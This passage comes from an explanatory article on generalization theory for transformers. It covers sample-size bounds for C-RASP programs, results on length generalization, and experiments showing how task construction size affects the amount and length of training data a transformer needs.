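The resulting numbers are still large. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' example is a bracket-checking program with seven operations and nine variables. For a network with seven layers, width 256 and 256 allowed values per weight, their formula gives about nine million training examples for an error rate below 10%, even ignoring a small constant in the width. The transformer that learned to handle 256 pairs of brackets in the seven-theory study had only 8,192. This doesn't contradict the bound, which gives a sufficient number of examples, not the minimum.

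The bound also assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't cover longer inputs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that there is no computable bound on the necessary training length for C-RASP programs in general, even at depth two, but restricted classes do have bounds. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives one for certain two-layer programs, and *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* proves that the number of examples needed for some restricted forms of C-RASP grows exponentially with the size of the smallest program.

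Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, address both the number and the length of training examples. They study transformers with fixed precision and no positional encoding, which can't compute majority at every length. If two such transformers agree on all strings up to some length C, they agree on all longer strings too. Training on strings only slightly longer than C is inefficient, because few of them show how the function behaves on long inputs. With an alphabet of two symbols and C = 10, raising the maximum string length from 10 to 20 cuts the number of examples the bound requires by a factor of about 600.

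Henry and colleagues tested these predictions with ordinary gradient-based training on three families of tasks, such as checking whether every symbol of an alphabet has appeared. Tasks that needed larger constructions also needed more and longer training strings, as predicted, while the size of the trained network had little effect. The bounds contain such large constants that they predict trends but not usable numbers. The researchers kept only runs that fit the training data perfectly, so the results don't cover failures like the one on eight-bit parity, where training never reached a perfect fit.
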